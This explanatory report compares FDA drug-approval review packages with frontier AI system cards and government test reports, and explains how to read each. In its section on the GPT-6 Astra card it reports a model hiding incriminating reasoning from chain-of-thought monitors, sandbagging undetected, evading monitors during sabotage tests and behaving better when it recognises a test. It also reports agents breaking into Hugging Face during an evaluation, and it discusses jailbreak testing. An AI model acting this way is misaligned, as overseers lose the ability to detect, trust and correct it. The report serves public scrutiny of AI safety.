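# Public reports on frontier AI model evaluations compared with FDA drug review documents

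## What drug regulators and AI developers publish

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains and releases it, usually publishes a report at release on what the model can do, what harm it could help cause, and which safeguards are in place. Government institutes in the UK and the US test some of the same models and publish their own results. California and the European Union have added reporting rules.

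Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. When the FDA approves a drug, the law requires it to publish its staff's assessments, including their disagreements. Drug makers and AI developers both know far more about their products than the public or the government does. The FDA's files are therefore a useful standard of comparison for the newer AI reports. They show how much of a technical judgement about a risky product an agency can make public.

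### How a drug is approved

The company that wants to sell a drug, called the sponsor, tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and files the results as a New Drug Application. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a patient guide to drug review, the application must contain reports on all studies, data and analyses, from the preclinical work to the Phase 3 trials, along with the proposed label, safety updates and any data from studies abroad. The review team can refuse to file an incomplete application and has 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete one.

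The reviewers divide the work by discipline. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and each discipline adds a supervisor's review. Inspectors visit the clinical sites and look for signs that someone fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The FDA also inspects the factories where the sponsor will make the drug. It uses all this work to answer the same few questions about every drug, chiefly whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

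A project manager then gathers the individual reviews, the inspection report and other documents into the action package, the record behind the decision. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. If the FDA declines to approve the application in its present form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why. The sponsor can respond with existing data, run more studies, appeal or give up. When a question needs outside advice, the FDA may also convene an advisory committee, a panel of experts that discusses the agency's questions in public and gives non-binding advice.

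Congress granted these powers in stages, after disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat that an American company put on sale in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was toxic, and the solvent was a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. A 1938 act then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object and no power to ask whether the drug worked. Congress added that power in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had rejected the application to sell it in the United States.

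### How a frontier model is released

A developer makes a frontier model by training it on a broad body of data with an enormous amount of computation, then training it further to behave in particular ways. The developer's staff test the model, choose safeguards and test those too. They may also let outside evaluators, people or organizations the developer does not employ, run their own tests or review the developer's evidence. The developer then decides whether to release the model.

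AI developers also set the standard for that decision. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but they set its thresholds for dangerous capability themselves. In the EU, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by experts under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other chairs, similarly has developers that sign the code write and apply their own criteria for acceptable risk. Drug sponsors also run their own trials, but the FDA judges the results.

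Governments test models only with the developers' consent. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Their access is not guaranteed. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had since dropped the request.

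President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary scheme in which developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not yet released the scheme's testing framework, which it had finished in August.

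Audits of AI developers may come next. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. In December the companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

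### The four kinds of AI report

| Report | Author | Main reader | Legal basis | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card (some developers call it a model card) | Developer | The public | None of its own | Usually at release |
| Government test report | UK AISI or CAISI | The public | None that compels a developer to take part | No fixed date |
| California transparency report | Developer | The public | SB 53, binding | Before or at release |
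| EU Model Report | Developer that has signed the code | The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Voluntary code under the EU's AI Act | Reaches the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts a delay |

The rows overlap because a developer can comply with SB 53's reporting duty by putting the required information in its system card. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the AI Act, but the obligations it helps a developer meet are legally binding.

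Of the four, the Model Report has the longest list of required contents and the smallest readership. The AI Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary without sensitive material, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Evaluation, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it completes. To interpret the count, a reader needs to know what the tasks were, how the testers scored them, how skilled people do on the same tasks, and how hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect the testers' lack of effort more than the model's ability.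 Signatories of the EU code must describe all of these in the Model Report, with human comparisons where they apply.

Developers use evaluations to judge risks, and the two main reporting regimes define the risks differently. In California the term is catastrophic risk. The State of California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

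- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training.

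The EU uses the term systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, defines it as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and sell the results.

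The EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure and does not depend on a single incident. If a model slowly worsened the mental health of millions of its users, that could count as a systemic risk, since the code lists public mental health among the examples signatories should consider. The same harm would be hard to fit into California's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore truthfully report in California that it had found no catastrophic risk, even if the same model raised a serious question of systemic risk under the EU's definition.

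Both terms also refer only to harm, while an FDA reviewer assesses whether a drug works and weighs its benefits against its risks. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that AI policy has focused on safety and given much less attention to whether products do what their makers promise.

### A reviewer that can say no

The most important difference for this report is authority. An FDA review comes from a body that did not make the drug and can keep it off the market. The AI Now Institute attributes the agency's strength to this control over market entry and finds that AI companies face no equivalent. A drug's sponsor has to hand over its data and answer reviewers' doubts because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. Industry fees help pay for FDA reviews, which limits the agency's independence. The institute considers this a real weakness, but the FDA can still refuse to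 approve a drug.

AI developers write three of the four reports themselves. UK AISI and CAISI did not make the models they test, but they cannot delay a release. The American order expressly creates no authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the EU code, developers do not need the AI Office to approve the Model Report before release. The company that wants to release a model is therefore the one that concludes, in its system card, that the model is safe enough to release. That conclusion may well be right, but readers need other grounds for trusting it.

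The idea of borrowing from the FDA goes back at least to Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms", which compared complex drugs to algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later called for drug-style trials of AI algorithms. A reader can use the FDA's documents as a standard without taking a side in the dispute over whether AI needs such an agency.

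Six questions bring out how close an AI report comes to that standard.

1. Who wrote it? One document may mix the developer's own text with an outside evaluator's findings. It matters whether the evaluator controlled the wording of its part, and who paid.

2. What decision does it explain? An FDA review ends in a yes or a no for a stated use of a drug. An AI report may explain a full release, a release to selected customers, or no decision at all.

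3. Did anyone re-analyse the data? Running a fresh test on a model is useful, but it is different work from taking the developer's own results and checking whether they support the developer's conclusion. FDA statisticians do that checking as a matter of course.

4. Can a reader find recorded disagreement? Specialists who look at the same evidence seldom agree on all of it. A report with one voice throughout may reflect real consensus, or an editor may have removed the dissent.

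5. Did experts discuss the evidence in public? The FDA does not do this for every drug, so the absence of a hearing means more for a novel or disputed risk than for a routine update.

6. Are omissions and refusals visible? California's law lets developers redact their reports, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Refusals are harder to see. The duty to publish in California begins when a developer deploys a model, and the duty to send a Model Report in the EU begins when the model goes on the market, so a model that fails its developer's tests and stays in the laboratory may leave no public document behind.

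## Reading an FDA review package

Anyone can read the file behind a new drug's approval, called an action package. The FDA's drug center, which reviews most medicines, began posting these packages on its Drugs@FDA website in about 2001, and Congress required their publication in 2007. *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Herder, Morten and Doshi, 2020) traces the law to a series of regulatory failures, including those over the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra. A package can run to hundreds of pages, and most of those pages do not explain the decision, so it helps to know what Congress required and who writes each document.

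### What Congress requires

Section 355(l)(2) of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish review packages only for drugs it approves, not for those it turns down.

Clause (A) requires the FDA to publish the action package within 30 days of approving a drug whose active moiety, the part of the molecule that produces the effect, is new to the agency. The same deadline applies to a biological product, such as an antibody, with a new active ingredient. For any other drug, the 30 days begin only when the FDA receives a third request for the package under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

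In practice the drug center goes further and posts packages for all original applications, whether or not anyone has asked, according to a Federal Register notice (FDA, 2019). It has posted reviews of supplements only after a FOIA request. Supplements are later applications in which a sponsor seeks, for example, a new use for a drug already on sale.

Clause (B) requires the FDA to publish the summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless the review needs redaction. The FDA can therefore hold back a summary that contains a trade secret until it publishes the rest of the package.

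Clause (C) lists what the package must contain:

- the documents the FDA generated in reviewing the application;
- documents from the drug's development that concern the application's format and content;
- the labeling the sponsor submitted;
- the summary review;
- the decision document of the division director and the office director;
- the names of the officials who took part in the decision and who consent to being named.

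Congress set the most detailed requirements for the summary review, which must give the conclusions of every discipline, the critical issues, the disagreements with the sponsor and within the review team, and how the team resolved them. It must also recommend an action and explain any nonconcurrence. The directors can concur in a brief statement, but if they disagree, they must write a separate review or an addendum.

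The list of names can be incomplete because staff may decline to appear on it. FDA's *SOPP 8401.7* (2022), a procedure for the center that handles vaccines and other biological products, gives staff seven business days to say whether they consent. A reviewer who declines can usually still be identified, because the FDA publishes the reviews with their authors' names.

Under clause (D), a scientific review counts as the work of the reviewer, and neither management nor the reviewer may alter it once it is final. A director who thinks a reviewer is wrong has to write a separate memo giving reasons, and the public gets both documents. The clause doesn't protect drafts. Under the drug center's manual, *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), a review becomes final when it is in the official archive with all its signatures.

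Clause (E) keeps the existing protection for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which is why readers will meet blacked-out passages.

### Who writes each document

The drug center's manual sets out a chain of authors, from the specialist who examines the data to the official who signs the letter.

| Document | Author | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline review | A specialist, for example in medicine, statistics or toxicology | The evidence in detail, with the specialist's own recommendation |
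| Secondary review | The leader of that discipline's team, if he or she disagrees with the specialist | The reasons for the difference |
| Cross-discipline team leader's review | The person who coordinates the disciplines | How the separate findings fit together |
| Division director's review | The head of the division responsible for the disease area | Usually serves as the summary review |
| Office director's memo | The division director's superior, when that person makes the decision | The final decision, and agreement or disagreement with the staff |
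| Consult review | Another FDA office | An answer to a specialized question |
| Meeting minutes | FDA staff | What the FDA told the sponsor before it applied |
| Approval letter, with the label | The FDA, which agrees the label's text with the sponsor | The exact use approved, and the conditions |

The benefit-risk assessment usually sits inside one of the senior reviews. The FDA sets it out as a table, with rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. One column gives the evidence and uncertainties, and another gives the reviewers' conclusions. The table puts the agency's doubts closer to its reasons for accepting them than any other part of the package does.

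Under the manual, the division director should discuss the decision or recommendation with the reviewers before filing a review. An office director should share a draft memo with the division director and the team leaders, and with the reviewers when feasible. Agreement between two memos is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their writers had not consulted each other.

### What the FDA posts, and what it leaves out

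In 2018 the drug center trimmed the packages it posts. According to slides the FDA showed at a public workshop in October 2020, the packages still contain the reviews, the director's memo, the main letters, the approved label, the list of names, and minutes of certain meetings held before the sponsor applied. The center stopped posting filing reviews, draft labels, emails asking the sponsor for information, and most other correspondence. *US FDA's Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that the center also stopped posting minutes of the mid-cycle and late-cycle meetings.

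The center's reason was speed, since its staff must check every page for confidential material before posting it. As a result, readers can see which questions the FDA settled but often can't see the discussion that settled them. Anyone who needs the missing documents can file a FOIA request. The biologics center's 2022 procedure calls for posting more, including emails and records of substantive phone calls.

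A reader in 2026 should expect the package for a drug with a new active ingredient to contain one joint review instead of separate reviews from each discipline. In *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2024), the FDA reported that it had adopted this format for such drugs, original biologics applications and some supplements, and planned to extend it.

The FDA may post a review package late. According to FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025), packages were often slow to appear even before the agency's 2025 staff cuts, which affected the people who post them and created a backlog. A missing package in the weeks after an approval is therefore poor evidence that the FDA is hiding something. Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the FDA also appeared to have paused its separate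 program for publishing complete response letters by November 2026.

### Where to start reading

FDA staff compile the package with the newest document first in each section. Starting from the decision and working down to the evidence is a quicker way to find out why the agency approved the drug than reading the package from the first page to the last.

1. Read the approval letter and the first page of the label. They give the use the FDA approved, which may be narrower than the one the sponsor wanted, and any studies the sponsor still has to do.

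2. Go to the benefit-risk assessment, then to the rest of the summary review. Write down the one or two issues on which the decision turned.

3. Look for a separate memo by a director. A short concurrence adds little, but a long memo often means that someone senior disagreed or thought the staff's reasoning incomplete.

4. Follow the decisive issue into the discipline review that deals with it. If the issue is liver damage, the toxicology and clinical safety sections deserve an hour and the manufacturing review probably doesn't.

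5. Finish with the minutes of the early meetings. They may show that the FDA had asked for a different trial, or had agreed years earlier to accept the one it got.

The summary review is normally the division director's review, though the FDA does not always give it that title. If the division director recommended refusal and the office director approved the drug anyway, both reviews count as the summary review under the manual, so readers need both. If the sponsor applied more than once, the summary review is the one that discusses the approval. The package also includes the reviews from earlier rounds, so readers can often trace the history of a drug that failed the first time.

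Readers can also look for irregularities in the summary review. The manual allows the FDA, in rare cases, to approve a drug before finishing the necessary inspections, but it must give its reasons in the summary review.

An FDA review can contain the sponsor's analysis as well as the agency's own, so it helps to check the source. In the FDA's newer template, the sample table of trials has a line showing whether the figures come from the agency's analysis or from the sponsor. According to the FDA's summary of the 2020 workshop, outsiders asked the agency to cut down on text pasted from sponsors' submissions.

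### The integrated review

The FDA has used three formats for its reviews. In the traditional format, each discipline wrote a separate document. The FDA later introduced the multidisciplinary review, which staff called the Unireview, in which each discipline wrote its own section of a single document. In June 2019 the FDA announced the integrated review, which the disciplines write together and organize by issue. For example, one section might discuss whether a heart safety signal is real, using clinical, statistical and toxicological evidence.

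The integrated review has three parts. The executive summary contains the decision, the benefit-risk assessment and a short account of any important differences of opinion. Its lead authors are the official who signs the decision, the division director, and the cross-discipline team leader or clinical reviewer. The interdisciplinary assessment, led by the reviewers, examines the evidence and the key issues. The third part contains detailed analyses from each discipline and separate reviews by anyone who disagrees with the decision or with a significant element of the other two parts. The FDA expects the first two parts to explain its action completely.

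The agency gave several reasons for the change. Outsiders had trouble finding the basis for a decision in packages of hundreds of pages. Reviewers would each describe the same trial in their own documents, and the repetition could obscure the reasoning. Working separately also delayed difficult discussions. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Uni Review Rolls Out Psychiatric Division Is Among Early Adopters*, an FDA manager named Farchione says parts of a review become clear only at the very end, and hopes that earlier discussion will spare staff some last-minute panic. The FDA also added medical editors to format documents and data scientists to produce standard safety tables.

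The FDA's evidence that the new process worked comes mostly from its own staff. In its surveys, 72% of reviewers agreed that the process helped the disciplines collaborate, and 83% said they had enough time to think through the important issues. Five of six directors agreed that no important information was missing from the finished document. That last result is weak because the directors had followed each application from the inside and could fill any gap from memory, which an outside reader can't do. However, outsiders at the workshop generally liked the new format and praised the benefit-risk table in particular.

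Meanwhile, the FDA had also tried to be more open by publishing parts of clinical study reports, which are companies' own detailed accounts of their trials. In 2018 it looked for sponsors who would allow this for fewer than ten applications in total. One sponsor agreed, and all the others it contacted declined. By 2019 the agency was considering whether to focus on integrated reviews instead.

### The objections

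Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected within two months. In *Comments on the Food and Drug Administration's June 27, 2019, Federal Register* (2019), it warned that joint writing could lead to groupthink and discourage reviewers from expressing minority views. It did not object to adding an integrated review to the separate ones. Herder and Doshi organized a similar comment, which 54 academics and researchers signed. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc* reported that industry also wanted to keep the individual memos, because companies use them to work out what the agency will want next time.

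Researchers also worried about losing material that separate reviews often contain and medical journals never publish: details of trial protocols and analysis plans, full lists of outcomes and side effects, and analyses of the same data by the sponsor and by the FDA. The FDA replied that the integrated review has the same level of data and analysis as the separate reviews, much of it in the third part. Some workshop participants who had looked at finished integrated reviews disagreed, because they found that the accounts of individual trials had lost detail.

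There is also a legal objection. Herder and colleagues argue that the 2007 law assumed individual reviews and that a jointly written one could amount to a prohibited alteration of each reviewer's work. They also found what they call a loophole. The law requires the FDA to publish the documents it generates, but if reviewers never write separate reviews, there are none to publish. They identify the HIV drug Dovato, approved in 2019, as the first to get an integrated review. No court had ruled on the question when they wrote in 2020.

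The alteration argument looks weak, since clause (D) protects only final reviews and co-authors change each other's drafts before anything is final. The practical objection is a good one for the same reason. Readers can compare two specialists' accounts if they were written separately, but co-authors agree on the wording first and leave only one account. The FDA does tell teams to describe meaningful differences even when they have resolved them. But a participant at the workshop gave an example of what this can miss. A reviewer may doubt a sponsor's explanation for missing data without dissenting from anything, and nobody has to record the doubt.

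Five years later, lawyers who read these packages professionally had similar complaints. Livornese (2024), in *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review*, reports that readers cannot always tell what individual reviewers thought or follow how the FDA reached a result. Livornese's firm had found mathematical and other obvious errors in underlying reviews, and such errors are hard to catch when the integrated review gives results without the working. Livornese proposes that the FDA also post the individual reviews, assuming that they already exist, but for at least one drug they did not.

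### The Balversa package

Balversa is the brand name of erdafitinib, a bladder cancer drug from Johnson & Johnson. The FDA approved it on 12 April 2019 and posted the reviews on 9 May, 27 days later, within the legal deadline. The package contained one multidiscipline review and no separate reviews, and the individual reviewers were listed.

In October 2019 Public Citizen filed a FOIA request for any documents by those reviewers that the FDA had used to write the joint review. The FDA did not respond, and the group sued. Public Citizen recounts that the agency then said it had no such records, and the group dropped the case. The court therefore never decided whether the FDA may work this way, but the suit established that no fuller set of Balversa reviews existed. Public Citizen treated the package as an early case of the integrated review. The package's label, "multidiscipline review", fits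 the Unireview better, a format in which each discipline at least keeps its own section.

The decision is in the approval letter and the executive summary of the joint review. Johnson & Johnson's *Balversa (erdafitinib) Receives U.S. FDA Approval for the Treatment of Patients* gives the terms. The FDA approved the drug for adults with advanced bladder cancer whose tumors had certain alterations in the FGFR3 or FGFR2 gene and whose disease had progressed during or after platinum chemotherapy. It granted accelerated approval, which it can give on early evidence that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients.

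A reader can infer the main uncertainty from that phrase and can look for it first in the benefit-risk assessment, then in the clinical and statistical sections. *Erdafitinib (Monograph)*, a drug reference entry, reports that tumors shrank enough to count as a response in 32.2% of patients, compared with roughly 10–20% historically for other single drugs given at that stage. The patients in the historical comparison came from other studies and may have differed in ways that affect the result. Tumor shrinkage also does not prove that a patient will live longer or feel better.

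A careful reader would also check whether the evidence covered everyone in the approved group. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Balversa*, which covers the same trial, reports that none of the six patients with FGFR2 fusions, one kind of FGFR2 alteration, responded. This doesn't show that the drug works in that group, though six patients are too few to show that it fails. The FDA still included FGFR2 alterations in its approval, so its reasons are worth looking for in the joint review.

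The conditions are in the approval letter and on the label. The sponsor had to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and continued approval could depend on the results. Doctors also had to use an FDA-approved genetic test to select patients.

In January 2024 the FDA amended the approval to cover only patients with FGFR3 alterations. The 2019 package predates that change, so a reader who wants the reasons needs the later letter and label, and may have to file a FOIA request for the underlying review.

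## Reading a developer's system card

A system card is a developer's own report on a model. No regulator sets the layout, so each company chooses its own headings and names for levels of danger.

The cards can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, runs to 319 pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71. Google DeepMind divides the material between two documents. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, is a summary containing what the company calls essential information, and the company publishes its full evaluation results in separate safety reports.

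A reader first needs to know which model the results describe. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A dangerous skill that testers measured on Mythos may be unavailable to a Fable user, and a good result for Fable's safeguards is not evidence that Mythos is safe. OpenAI adds models to existing cards. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documented GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, so a reader interested in Terra needs both documents.

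The title pages of the Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cards give the company as author and, unlike FDA reviews, name no individual.

Two blog reviews go through the November 2026 cards in order and are good guides to them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Anthropic's card, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers OpenAI's. The table gives the section numbers for the main topics in those two cards and in OpenAI's September card.

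| Topic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 2 (biology, autonomy) and 3 (cybersecurity) | 2.1 | 10 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4 and 5 | 2.2 | 5 (jailbreaks, prompt injection) |
| The model's own conduct | 6 | 4 | 8 and 9 |
| Internal or pilot use | 6.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Some tests by outsiders | 2.3.6 (METR), 6.5.7 (UK AISI) | 4.1.7.1 (UK AISI) | 5.2 (Gray Swan), 8.8 (UK AISI, Apollo Research), 9.3 (UK AISI) |

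OpenAI moved the dangerous-capability chapter from tenth place to second between September and November. That helps readers, because the release depends on the judgement in that chapter. In a card with the older layout, it makes sense to read the overview and then skip to that chapter.

### Thresholds in the developers' frameworks

Each of these developers publishes a safety framework and applies it to one model in each system card. These frameworks center on thresholds, capability levels that call for stronger protection. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the usual scheme. The company identifies the levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, tests whether a model has reached them, and prepares safeguards in advance.

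A developer may therefore still release a model that reaches a threshold, with more protection, whereas a drug fails when the FDA sends a complete response letter. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its lower High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI published all three findings on 17 November 2026, the day it released the model.

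The labels aren't equivalent across companies. Anthropic has two biology thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2, separate threat models for autonomy, and an overall rating of alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorts the main risks into malicious use and loss of control. Nobody has published a table matching OpenAI's levels to Anthropic's, so comparisons that treat them as a single scale may mislead.

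Developers mostly define thresholds in words, which leaves room for judgement when they interpret test scores. They also have little evidence for where to set the thresholds. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it based its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

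### Cybersecurity in the GPT-6 Astra card

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the company released it on 3 September 2026. Its system card therefore has to support the conclusion that the model is dangerous when skilled people use it, but can still be made available to the public.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first explains the threshold for a Critical model. Given suitable tools and access, such a model needs no step-by-step human help to discover security holes that nobody knew about and to work out new attacks that use them, and it can do this against many systems with strong defenses.

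According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the main result is that Astra, in tests led by experts, found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. It also built working exploits.

A careful reader would now compare the result with the wording of the threshold. Browsers and kernels are among the best-defended software there is, so Astra clearly meets the requirement for well-defended targets. Whether it meets the requirement for "many" systems is harder to judge, because OpenAI decides how many are enough. The reader would also check chapter 10 for what the experts did. If they only chose the targets and checked the exploits, the model worked alone in the sense the threshold requires, but the result is weaker if they steered it whenever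 it got stuck.

These doubts would matter more if OpenAI had concluded that Astra was below the threshold. The company had a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating, since the higher one brought delay and extra safeguards. A Critical rating may also advertise a model's power, but on the whole the finding is easy to believe.

The case for release needs more scrutiny. It rests on several protections, and the card has different evidence for each.

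Astra's own refusals are one layer of protection. OpenAI tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse. One set of evaluations used fixed prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. OpenAI generated half the prompts in each evaluation with an attacker model that it had not used to make training data, which is a sensible check that Astra had learned more than the answers to familiar attacks. Astra had high refusal rates on these prompts. In another test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt in a series. It did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI ran both without the filters that protect the public product, so the results don't measure the product's full protection.

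OpenAI also restricted how people can use Astra. According to The Next Web (2026), the model refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, and safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like offensive security. Business customers get access only after an administrator turns the model on. OpenAI planned to offer vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests.

The card's worst news about protections concerns automated monitoring. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. Its internal monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could perform badly on purpose without detection when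 testers told it to, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that in most of these tests it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

OpenAI says it relies mainly on Astra being well aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developer intends, and uses monitoring as an additional safeguard. Its evidence includes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also told readers to weigh the results alongside evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better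 in it than in ordinary use.

These two parts of the argument depend on each other more than the overview suggests. If Astra behaves well partly because it recognizes tests, monitoring in ordinary use matters more, and monitoring is the layer that got weaker. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting both facts plainly, but it still asks readers to accept that the layers are strong enough together, without giving a figure in the overview for how strong they need to be.

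The card also covers use inside the company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model this capable even before anyone outside can use it. OpenAI had a recent reason to take this seriously, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra, set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused work that did not comply. Readers can't check any of this. An FDA inspector can visit a drug factory, but nobody with comparable authority inspects OpenAI's controls.

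Five of the seven headline points in the overview compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in Astra's favor. These comparisons are useful but don't show whether the release is acceptable. A more capable model can do more damage each time its safeguards fail, so it may need to be much safer than its predecessor to keep the total risk from rising.

Improvements in safeguards may not last from one version to the next. In September, OpenAI described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than earlier models. In November, according to Mowshowitz, it reported that jailbreak resistance had slipped in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests those models refuse. A card's conclusions about safeguards therefore apply only to the version the developer tested.

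### Where a card resembles an FDA review

A good card shares some qualities with an FDA summary review. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, states a decision, gives reasons for it and discloses a serious weakness. Its change log lists corrections made after publication.

In other respects a system card is closer to the sponsor's application, because the company that wanted to release the model also chose the tests, defined a passing result and decided what to publish. In one set of Astra's safety tests, for instance, an answer counts as safe if OpenAI's own policies allow it. The score therefore measures compliance with those policies and can't show whether they are strict enough.

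A system card also contains much less detail than a drug application. Readers get tables, charts and selected examples, but they usually can't recalculate a score or find out whether the developer ran a test it didn't report.

Outside testers narrow this gap a little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with some filters turned off, that rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests.

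### How complete the cards are

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported about one model each. For each area of risk, it recorded whether the developer had published tests, how detailed they were, whether the results were numerical and compared with people or other models, and whether the developer had related them to its framework. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus in high detail over 16 pages of its card. Google DeepMind reported numerical results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in moderate detail, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1. These models are now old, but readers can still apply the institute's questions to a new card.

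*AI Transparency Atlas*, a paper from December 2025, examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Together these used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. The paper then set out a checklist with eight sections and 23 subsections, giving the most weight to safety evaluation and critical risk, and used language models to score 50 models against it. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. Models lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

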